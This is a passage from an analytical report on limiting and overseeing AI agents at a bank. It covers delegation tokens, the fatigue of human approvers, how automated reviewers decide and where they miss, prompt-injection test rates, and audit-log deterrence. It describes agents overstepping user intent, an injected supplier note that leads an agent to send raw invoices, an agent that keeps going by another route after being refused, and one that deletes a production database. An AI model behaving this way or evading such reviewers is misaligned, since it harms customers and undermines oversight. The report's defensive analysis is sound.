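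AgentCap limits what one agent can hand to another. A token passed to a helper must cover the same action on the same data, with no more uses, no later expiry and fewer remaining handovers than the original. In Suresh and Gao's own tests, AgentCap refused all nine attempts to get around these limits. They also wrote a program that searches a set of rules for dangerous pairs before the agent starts running. In a customer-service example with eight permissions, the program checked all 28 pairs and found no way to combine sensitive data with outside communication. It also found that two of the rules contradicted each other, so no agent could have deleted a customer's record, even when asked to.

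Such checks cover only the systems they can monitor. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it to an outside service for processing. An agent may do both in what looks to its user like a single step. If the outside service then passes the document on, the bank's rules have no effect unless the service also enforces them.

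### When hospitals made access tight

People also need access that nobody planned for, and hospitals have dealt with this for decades. A nurse may have to open the record of a patient who arrived on her ward ten minutes ago, and the patient could die if the system blocks the nurse. Many hospitals therefore let staff override the normal limits in an emergency, a practice known as "breaking the glass," and log each override.

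Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such overrides and found the overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions." A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives figures for a Norwegian study that may be the same one. In that study, staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves, and about 45% of all users had done so.

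The staff more likely used the override because their roles didn't give them the access their jobs required than because they were snooping. But such frequent use made the limits much less useful, because a curious employee who opens a neighbor's record is far harder to spot among 50,000 overrides than among ten.

The opposite problem is permissions that staff hold and never use. A company can count these by comparing what each role allows with what its logs show people in that role did over a year. Good public figures are hard to find. A simple count would also exaggerate how many permissions a company could safely remove, because an employee may go a year without needing one and then need it within minutes.

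A bank that narrows its agent's permissions could have the same problem as the hospital. If the agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and lacks something it needs in 21% of them, as in Noyan's test, it will request 210 exceptions a day. If the loan officers get used to granting them all, the agent will have its old permissions back.

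## Do human approvals stop harmful actions?

Loan officers who see 210 requests a day will probably stop reading them. Researchers have begun to measure how many harmful actions requiring approval still stops when this happens, and the result depends on who approves the requests.

With self-approval, a bank employee who gives an agent a task also approves its actions. She may catch an agent's mistake or a prompt injection, but this won't stop insider misuse, because a teller who asks for her ex-husband's file will also approve the agent's request to open it. Second-person approval can stop her, because a supervisor who didn't ask for the file has to agree. In automated review, another AI model checks each action before it runs. The best-documented automated reviewer mainly checks whether the user authorized the action, so it would probably approve the teller's request too, unless the bank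 had added a rule against what she was doing.

Most measurements cover people using coding agents who either approve actions themselves or rely on automated review. The evidence is weakest for approval by a second person, which matters most for insider misuse.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an artificial environment where prompts asked them to approve commands. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran in either case.

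The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, which the company calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the automated reviewer alone. The other 110 would still have run.

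Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue, though the testers who had seen 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even fresh testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation, and shortening sessions alone would not make a bank's employees reliable reviewers.

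Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want a good result. The testers had nothing to lose if the artificial codebase broke, and an engineer guarding her own company's database would probably check more carefully. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the company doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the reviewer blocked in this experiment. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for these problems to explain entirely, but 13.6% is a bad estimate of what a bank supervisor would catch.

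### What real users do with prompts

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March. A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read them. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different design, so this rate doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step.

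Many users avoid permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which an agent can use to run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. This is consistent with what Zhong and colleagues found, that some users turn prompts off rather than answer hundreds per session. A company that requires approval for every command may therefore lead users to switch off approvals entirely.

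In May and June 2026, Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

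This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and some may save manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also depend on which sessions got flagged. If auto mode's sessions are flagged more often for trivial reasons, a smaller share of its flagged sessions will involve serious harm, even if the reviewer prevents nothing.

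### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder, run without review. For most others, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages it has opened. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and the reviewer doesn't see instructions hidden in a web page.

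The review has two stages. A quick filter, told to lean toward blocking, gives a yes or no. If the answer is no, the model reviews the action again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the filter alone wrongly stopped 8.5%, and the full process wrongly stopped 0.4%. An agent whose action is blocked usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the human.

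The March version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer took that as permission to overwrite the change's history.

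Anthropic has since improved the reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and the reviewer missed 12% of them before the changes and 7% after.

Clearer instructions seem to help too. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automated reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files, for which the researchers could verify what the agent was permitted to touch. Permission checking improved when the scope of the agent's authorization was explicit. The reviewers also differ in what they read. Codex's reviewer sees shortened versions of the agent's tool results and can look things up, so it could check whose job an agent is about to cancel, but hidden instructions in those results could also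 reach it.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. Auto mode's reviewer accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are more informative about automated review. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automated reviewer switched on.

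### Requests that look harmless

Some bad requests would get past even an attentive person, because the approval prompt doesn't show what is wrong with them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only." A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. A sensible person would approve it, because the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable.

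Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review 12 requests each, for 960 decisions in total. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
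| The same facts, arranged as a summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last screen showed that the attachment had been built from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The screen also showed the original instruction, but it was left to the reviewer to compare the two.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary contained only information that was also in the full log, and its adjusted advantage over the log was an uncertain 7.9 percentage points (95% interval: 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). The summary did not help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where each screen led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. Only 20 people used each screen, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis.

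These volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, stopping 45% of unsafe requests even with the plainest screen. One likely reason is that half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, so anyone who had just refused one had reason to expect another, while Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command in a whole session. The volunteers also had nothing to do except review 12 requests, whereas the prompts interrupted the testers' coding. The people and the tasks differed too, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

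A bank would be closer to the testers' situation. Suppose one in every 1,000 of its agent's requests is unsafe, and its reviewers managed to perform as well as the volunteers who saw the summary. They would have a 76% chance of stopping the unsafe request, but they would also refuse about 142 legitimate ones and spend more than nine hours reviewing all 1,000. The reviewers would not keep that up. They would get used to approving requests, and the approval rate would rise toward the 97% seen in Claude Code.

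### When the user likes the extra step

Outside programming, users may approve an action because they like it, even if it goes beyond their request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. These included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

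People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the 7 excessive ones. For another group, an automated reviewer let 8 of the 18 actions run and sent the other 10 to the user. Those 10 included all 7 excessive actions, but users approved 46% of the excessive ones. This is a reason for caution about letting users approve their own flagged actions. Claude Code's reviewer avoids this problem in most cases by blocking the action instead of asking the user.

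The remaining group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. It isn't clear why they approved so many. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomized. The few "never" rules held, blocking 31 actions without anyone having to pay attention. A company's administrators can write "never" rules for everyone, which amounts to narrowing permissions.

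Some of these approvals weren't mistakes. Among people asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were traveling. A person planning her own holiday has the right to authorize extra steps. At the bank, a loan officer might welcome her agent's offer to look through an applicant's card spending. If she approves, the agent is obeying her, but the data belongs to the customer and the bank has its own rules about it. Self-approval can't enforce those rules when the user doesn't care about them.

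### Reviewers over time

If attention wears out, asking for more approvals could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this. The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action after $\ell$ reviews is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the number of reviews she can do before she tires. She catches everything up to that point, then loses two percentage points with each further review until she is down to 20%.

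Turan ran the model on 125 deliberately difficult actions with $C = 25$. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the software sent her only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% got through. An attacker could also exploit her fatigue by hiding one malicious request among many dull ones. A malicious request placed after 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time if the software sent most routine actions for review.

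Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed curve, and nobody fitted that curve to data from real people. Anthropic's testers caught 17% of dangerous commands when fresh, far below 100%. Their results still allow a rough check of the idea. Suppose a filter removes enough prompts to keep reviewers at their early rate of 17% instead of the later 5%. With the filter, reviewers catch more dangerous commands than they would without it, as long as more than $5/17$, or about 29%, of those commands still reach them. Only a very bad filter would fail that test, but catching 17% of the dangerous commands that remain is still not much protection.

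Some evidence also comes from real work over several months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers could approve the code, comment on it or request changes before it went into the project. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between each person's first tenth of reviews and last tenth, comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%.

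Reviewers seem to have changed how they treated agents in particular. In January 2025 they approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of changes written by people in the same projects. By June their approval rate was about 10 percentage points higher for agents' changes than for people's.

Yu and colleagues take the decline in comments as a sign of habituation, but the agents may also have improved, and better code would give reviewers less to comment on. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They found that the rise in approvals tracked reviewers' experience more closely than the date, which counts somewhat against the idea that agents improved for everybody. But experience and date are hard to separate, because each person's later reviews also come at later dates.

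Reviewers also took longer to respond, with a median of 13.5 hours in the later half, up from 3.9 in the earlier half. This includes time a change spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't mean that anyone read it for longer. For a company, the delay is a drawback of requiring approval even if reviewers stay careful.

### Asking a second person

Code review resembles approval by a second person, although some reviewers may have given the agent its task themselves. There seems to be no published experiment in which one employee asks an agent for something harmful and a colleague decides whether to allow it.

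A second reviewer should help, but perhaps less than people expect. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and their misses are independent, both will miss $0.864^2$, or about 75%, so together they would catch about 25%. In practice their misses won't be independent, because a supervisor who sees that the loan officer has already approved something may assume that she checked it. The supervisor's review adds more when the loan officer is the one misusing the AI, because her own approval then gives no protection.

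After an outage in December 2025, Amazon introduced safeguards that included mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows cloud customers what they are spending, in one region. The Financial Times blamed AI, but Amazon rejected that account and attributed the outage to a misconfigured role, meaning that someone had broader permissions than intended. Because peers review access rather than each command, they have far fewer decisions to make.

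In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools and said only one of the outages involved AI. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. However, NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day program covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers, and quoted an internal document in which a senior vice president called it "controlled friction." Amazon most likely added checks for changes to its most important systems, whether or not anyone had used AI to make them.

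None of this shows whether the sign-offs worked, because Amazon has not published outage counts from before and after. Even a drop in outages would not prove that they worked, because companies tend to add controls after an unusually bad period, and the next few months would probably look better anyway. The wiki case also shows a limit of approval by a second person. A senior engineer would have caught the bad advice only if she knew the page was out of date.

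Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, is skeptical of routine approval. The Next Web quoted him in June 2026 as saying that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard."

Periodic access reviews are an older kind of check by a second person. Every few months, a manager gets a list of her employees and their permissions and confirms who still needs what. She might notice permissions left over from someone's previous job. But the list could have 600 lines, nearly all of them fine, and approving everything is the quickest way to finish. Anthropic's testers did badly in that situation. Good data is hard to find on how many unneeded permissions these reviews remove, or on whether companies that do the reviews have less misuse.

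### Fewer gates

A bank that takes these results seriously would rarely ask people for approval. It would use narrow permissions and automated review for routine actions, and require human approval only for actions it can't undo, such as sending customer data outside the bank or paying a new recipient. Some of these actions would no longer need approval if the bank made them reversible. After Railway added its 48-hour delay to every kind of deletion, a deletion approved by mistake could be stopped before the data was lost.

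The approval screen should show the original request, exactly what will happen, and where any attached data came from. Based on interviews with programmers, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts also show whether an action can be undone. For the mortgage agent, a useful screen might read, "This file contains the incomes of 212 applicants. The recipient has never received a file from the bank. You cannot recall it after sending." If the loss would fall on customers or the bank, someone other than the person who made the request should decide.

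Asking for approval earlier may also help. Users push back on plans much more than on single commands, and agents that consulted their user overstepped less often in AuthorizationBench, although neither finding shows that asking earlier prevents harm. The agent should also have to follow the approved plan. One programmer in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach.

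Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although its own study found that people miss 86% of dangerous commands. That study measured people clicking through routine prompts. Nobody has run the same test on an engineer who sees two requests a week and knows that each one could take down the company's website.

The largest gap in the case for fewer approval gates is that the experiments lasted only minutes or hours, and none took place inside a company with its own deadlines and managers. Rare requests should get more attention, but a supervisor who sees five a day and finds nothing wrong for a year may become as careless as one who sees 200. The advice also depends on software that can identify irreversible actions. When Yan had a model sort tools by their descriptions, a rule against a category of action failed to stop 14% of the tools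 in that category.

A bank could test its approval process by copying Anthropic's method. Once or twice a month, its security team could send a supervisor a fake request that she ought to refuse, and count how many she approves. She would know that such tests happen but not when. The tests might also keep her alert, since some of the suspicious requests she saw would then be ones she should refuse.

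## Do audit logs deter or catch misuse by insiders?

If a teller's role covers every customer file and she approves her own AI agent's requests, neither permissions nor approvals will keep her out of her ex-husband's account. The bank's audit log might still help the bank catch her afterward, or it might deter her from looking because she expects to be caught.

Catching a bank employee who opens a file without a business reason takes five steps. The system has to record the lookup and tie it to the employee instead of to a shared account. A person or program then has to notice the entry, judge that the employee had no business reason to open the file, and act on it. If each step works 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones worked, the bank deals with only $0.9^5$, or about 59%, of such lookups. Better logging software mainly improves the first two steps, but a company can easily fail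 to notice the entry.

Memorial Healthcare System runs six hospitals in Florida. From April 2011 to April 2012, someone opened its patient records every day with the login of a person who had left an affiliated doctor's office, affecting 80,000 people. According to the US health department's announcement *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017), Memorial did not regularly review its activity records, although several of its own risk analyses had identified this problem. It had also failed to close the login.

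### What an AI log has to add

When a bank teller's AI agent opens her ex-husband's file, the database entry doesn't show why. Only asking about him by name would clearly be misuse. She may instead have asked for a list of overdrawn customers that happened to include him, or the agent may have picked the wrong file when she asked about someone else.

| What to record | What it tells an investigator |
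|---|---|
| Prompt | What the teller asked for |
| Retrieved data | Which files or passages reached the model |
| Tool calls | Which searches, messages and changes the agent made, and with what inputs |
| Origin of each choice | Whether the teller named the file or the agent selected it |

The retrieved data needs its own record because an assistant may answer from a search index that holds copies of the bank's documents. Nobody then opens the original file, so the system that stores it logs no access.

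It is harder to record where a choice came from. Software could check whether the customer's name or account number appeared in the teller's request, which would separate the first case from the other two. A teller who knew about the check could get around it by asking for everyone on her ex-husband's street. To catch her, an investigator would need to read the prompt and know where he lives.

AI logs may be better evidence of a user's motive than older kinds of logs, because people type things to an assistant that they would never type into a database. For example, a teller might ask whether a customer "is hiding money from me."

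### An email the same night

The most direct evidence on what happens when an employer acts on its log comes from a large academic medical center. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 medical staff whom the hospital's monitoring system flagged between January and July 2018 for opening, without permission, the records of patients they weren't treating. The night they were flagged, 219 of them received an email saying that the hospital had identified the access, knew of no work-related purpose for it, and considered unauthorized access a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

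By the end of July, 4 of the 219 people who got the email (2%) had committed another violation, compared with 90 of the 225 who didn't get it (40%). Those 90 people committed 326 further violations in total.

The hospital logged both groups in the same way, so the trial tested the effect of the warning, not of logging. Logging alone didn't deter everyone, since all 444 people had improperly opened a record in a logged system, and 90 of those who received no warning did so again. But the trial included only people who had already broken the rules, so it can't show how many of their colleagues logging had deterred.

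The email may have worked by teaching employees the rule rather than by scaring them. The hospital required written authorization even for family members' records, and some staff may not have known that. In the control group, 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient as the first one, which would fit an employee who keeps checking on a sick relative or colleague. The email could also have worked by showing employees that somebody was watching. Actual punishment can't explain the difference, because the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

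The trial also provides little evidence about whether warnings protect new victims. Only 13 of the control group's repeat violations involved a different patient, compared with none in the warned group. The typical offender in this trial was like the bank's teller, who is interested in one particular customer, and unlike an employee who sells customer lists.

The paper calls the trial nonrandomized but says that the hospital "randomly selected" who got the email, without explaining how. Its description of the statistics mentions Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which must be left over from another study. Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells monitoring of access to patient records, so he had a commercial interest in the result. The gap between 2% and 40% is far too large to be chance in groups of this size, but it comes from one hospital, and the monitoring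 system would have missed anyone who responded to the email by asking a colleague to look.

### Weekly reports on waiters

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) uses data from 392 restaurants in five American chains to study theft. The restaurants' computers already recorded every order and payment. The chains then bought software that searched those records for signs of theft and sent each manager a weekly report naming the waiters involved. In the most common scam, after a customer pays for a drink, the waiter moves the drink to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing, reprints the first bill and pockets the difference.

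The vendor, NCR, also ran the software on records from before each restaurant adopted it, so the researchers could compare theft before and after. Identifiable theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. The weekly drop grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, so it wasn't a brief reaction to the new software, although the data didn't cover a third month for every restaurant.

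Managers rarely fired anyone. Replacing waiters was expensive and accusing them caused resentment, so most managers told staff in general terms that the software existed. The reduction in theft came mainly from the same people stealing less. The abstract of the 2015 version of *Cleaning House* reaches the same conclusion. Known thieves were also more likely to leave, apparently by choice.

Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%, more than 100 times the fall in identifiable theft. Pierce and colleagues suggest that servers worked harder for tips to replace the lost income, or that the software had detected only a small part of the theft. Managers may also have supervised more closely in general once they had the reports. The rise is evidence that servers didn't just switch to scams the software couldn't recognize.

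This was not a randomized experiment, but the installation dates followed the NCR team's schedule and had little relation to how much theft a restaurant had. When the researchers assigned false dates at random, the effect disappeared. NCR supplied both the data and the account of the schedule. Pierce and colleagues also cite an earlier field experiment by Nagin and colleagues, in which some call center workers fabricated fewer donations when the risk of an audit was higher.

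Both the hospital and the restaurants already had the records, and staff changed their behavior because they found out that someone was using those records.

### What employees say would stop them

Deterrence theory, which comes from criminology, holds that people are less likely to break a rule if they expect punishment to be certain, severe and quick. Much of the research on computer misuse tests this by asking employees what they intend to do.

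Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019), in *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, surveyed 303 staff at a Taiwanese hospital. Employees who thought punishment was certain were more likely to say they would follow the privacy policy. A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived certainty went with a 0.36-standard-deviation increase in intention to comply. The corresponding increases were 0.16 for perceived severity of punishment and 0.41 for belief that the hospital monitored its computers.

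These numbers come from answers on a seven-point scale, and an employee who looks up her neighbors has good reason to give the approved answer. The survey was anonymous, but a coordinator for the respondents' departments helped hand it out and collect it. The researchers surveyed whichever units were willing. The survey also probably did not separate the severity of punishment from its certainty. One of its two questions on severity asked whether the hospital disciplines employees who break the rules, which is more about how likely punishment is than how harsh.

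Even so, the ranking agrees with a meta-analysis by Pratt and colleagues, cited by Kuo and colleagues, in which certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity, especially for white-collar offenses. It also fits the hospital trial, where an email that carried no punishment had a large effect. The bank would probably deter more misuse by showing tellers that somebody reads the log than by threatening harsher penalties.

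### How companies find out

Tips expose more insider fraud than audits or automated monitoring do. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of employees and managers defrauding their own organizations. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and more than half of the tips came from other employees. Internal audit uncovered 15%, management review 13%, and automated monitoring of transactions and data at most 5%. The typical fraud had lasted 12 months before it was detected.

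ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026) found that roughly half of the organizations it surveyed look for anomalies or use automated red flags. Organizations that monitored their data had losses roughly half as large as those of organizations that didn't, although they may have been better run in other ways. Software may catch some frauds while they are still small, so that nobody calls in a fraud examiner. None of these figures includes frauds that nobody discovered.

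Snooping is probably even harder to discover than fraud, because no money goes missing and the victim rarely finds out. A patient of BayCare, another Florida health care provider, said that a stranger had contacted her with photographs of her printed medical records and a video of someone scrolling through them on a screen. Investigators identified the login used to open her records only after she complained in October 2018. It belonged to a former staff member of a doctor's practice. BayCare paid $800,000 to settle potential violations that included a failure to review activity records regularly (HHS, 2025).

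Some hospitals search their logs without waiting for a complaint. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that combines personnel data with access records and flags employees who open the files of co-workers, relatives, neighbors or VIPs. A bank could use similar software to flag a teller who opened the file of someone at her own address, but it could easily miss her opening the file of an ex-husband who had moved away and never shared her surname.

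### Mostly false alarms

Auditing rules for health records also flag many innocent lookups, such as when a nurse in a small town opens a neighbor's record to treat them. Hedda and colleagues (2018) found in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* that five simple reasons explained 16% to 43% of flagged accesses.

In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) used records of over 10 million accesses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. These accesses had set off more than 26,000 alerts, or about one for every 400 accesses. They write that most alerts in such systems are false and that organizations get far more than they can investigate, but they state this as background and did not measure it.

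An invented example shows why false alarms dominate even when the software is good. Suppose the bank's staff open a million customer files a year, and 100 of those lookups are snooping. The software flags 80% of the snooping and only 0.25% of the legitimate lookups. The share of alerts that are real is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 100}{0.8 \times 100 + 0.0025 \times 999{,}900} \approx 3\%.$$

The bank gets 80 real alerts and 2,500 false ones. At 20 minutes each, checking them takes 860 hours, about half an employee's working year. Software that caught every snooper would raise the share of alerts that are real from 3% to about 4%, while halving the false alerts would raise it to 6%. If the bank then introduces agents that open ten times as many files for legitimate reasons, and snooping stays the same, it will get 25,000 false alerts and only 0.3% of alerts will be real. The alerts that labs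 send to customers, such as those under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would add to these.

The hospital later confirmed that every access in its email trial was a real violation, so the trial doesn't show how staff react when about 31 of every 32 people who get the email have done nothing wrong. A mistaken email does less harm than a mistaken firing, but staff might learn to ignore the emails or hesitate to open files they need. NCR had designed its restaurant software to avoid false accusations, even though that meant missing many thefts.

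Yan and colleagues propose using warnings to deter more snooping with a limited number of investigations. Suppose a snooper at a bank gains 1 point if nobody investigates and loses 9 if somebody does. A 10% chance of an investigation removes her incentive to snoop, but the bank can investigate only 5% of suspicious lookups. Without warnings, she goes ahead every time. The system could show "Your access may be investigated" on half of the suspicious lookups, chosen at random, and the bank could use all its investigations on those. A snooper who sees the warning then faces a 10% chance of an investigation and has no reason to continue. This stops half the snooping without any extra investigations.

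Yan and colleagues tested the idea on Vanderbilt's real access records, but with simulated attackers who know the odds and act on them. Real tellers may be more easily frightened, or may stop noticing the warning after a month. The model also includes the loss when honest employees see a warning and give up. In 2018, Vanderbilt introduced a simpler version, a pop-up that asks staff to give a reason before they open the records of celebrities and other public figures.

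### What the law requires

US health-privacy rules require hospitals to keep audit logs, regularly review them and similar records, and apply "appropriate sanctions" to staff who break the security rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))*, a compliance guide, notes that the security rule doesn't specify which events to log or how long to keep the records, so the rule doesn't explicitly require hospitals to log prompts or an AI agent's tool calls.

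The certification standard for health-record software, *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information*, requires the software to log actions by default and let only a limited set of users turn logging off. The software must not be able to change or delete log entries, and it must detect tampering with them. An AI assistant that a hospital buys separately may not have to meet this standard.

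The European Union's AI Act requires organizations that deploy "high-risk" AI systems to monitor them and to keep the system-generated logs they control for at least six months. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. Assessing a person's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, so the rule would cover a European bank's agent that scored mortgage applicants but probably not one that only reminded applicants about missing documents.

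These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

Keeping logs for six months may also be too short for catching insiders. In ACFE's banking cases, the median fraud went undetected for eight months. A bank that deleted its logs after six months, the legal minimum, would have lost the first two months of evidence by then.

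### Agents have no job to lose

Deterrence doesn't carry over to AI agents. An agent typically starts its next session with no memory of a warning, unless the company adds the warning to its standing instructions. Like any other written rule, the warning then makes overstepping less likely but doesn't prevent it.

The bank can stop the agent in seconds by revoking its token. It can narrow the permissions of every copy of the agent at once, whereas it would have to email 500 tellers individually. Agents in AuthorizationBench also tended to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks, so a single log entry may help the bank find a fault that would otherwise keep recurring.

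But agents' logs have to be reviewed much faster. A weekly report was soon enough for waiters who stole a few dollars at a time, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds. The bank needs software that reads the log as it is written and suspends an agent's token when something looks wrong, for example when a mortgage agent opens 500 files in a minute. This software can be more sensitive than the alerts on staff because agents don't resent false accusations, though the delay may annoy waiting customers.

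The bank can still deter the employee who instructs the agent if the log records her request. If the log records only the agent's name, the bank has nobody to warn. If it lists her name beside every file the agent chose on its own, she may get warnings about customers she has never heard of, and she will have little reason to take later warnings seriously.

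## Do companies with AI access controls have fewer incidents?

Companies with AI access controls probably have fewer incidents, but nobody has shown it. The hospital and restaurant studies compared what staff did with and without a particular measure. But the most quoted evidence on AI access controls comes from a survey of companies that had all suffered a data breach, and its published figures leave out much of the data needed for a comparison.

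### The 92% figure

IBM's yearly report on the cost of data breaches is based on interviews by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The 2026 edition covers 602 organizations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five had an AI-related breach (an attack on AI models or applications), and 92% of those "lacked proper AI access controls." Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) puts the share with an AI-related breach at 21% and lists role-based access and multifactor authentication among these controls.

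That is about 126 companies, of which roughly ten had proper controls. A year earlier, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* put the share without proper controls at 97%, not 92%. Only 13% of the 600 organizations in that edition had an AI-related breach, or about 78 companies, of which roughly two had proper controls. Ponemon recruits a different sample each year, so the fall from 97% to 92% is not evidence that companies have improved.

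The 92% figure covers only companies that had an AI-related breach, so it doesn't show that missing access controls contributed to the breaches. We also need to know what share of companies without a breach lacked proper controls. If that share was also 92%, companies with the controls were breached at the same rate as companies without them.

### Working the comparison

IBM also reports that only 40% of organizations were "using access controls on AI models and data." Emerging Europe, which worked from the full report, describes this as 40% of all breached organizations. If the questions behind the 40% and the 92% mean the same thing, we can calculate the remaining figures.

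| | AI-related breach | Other breaches only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 |
| Lacked them | 116 | 245 | 361 |
| Total | 126 | 476 | 602 |

On these numbers, 8% of the companies with an AI-related breach had controls, compared with about 48% of the others. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{10/116}{231/245} \approx 0.09,$$

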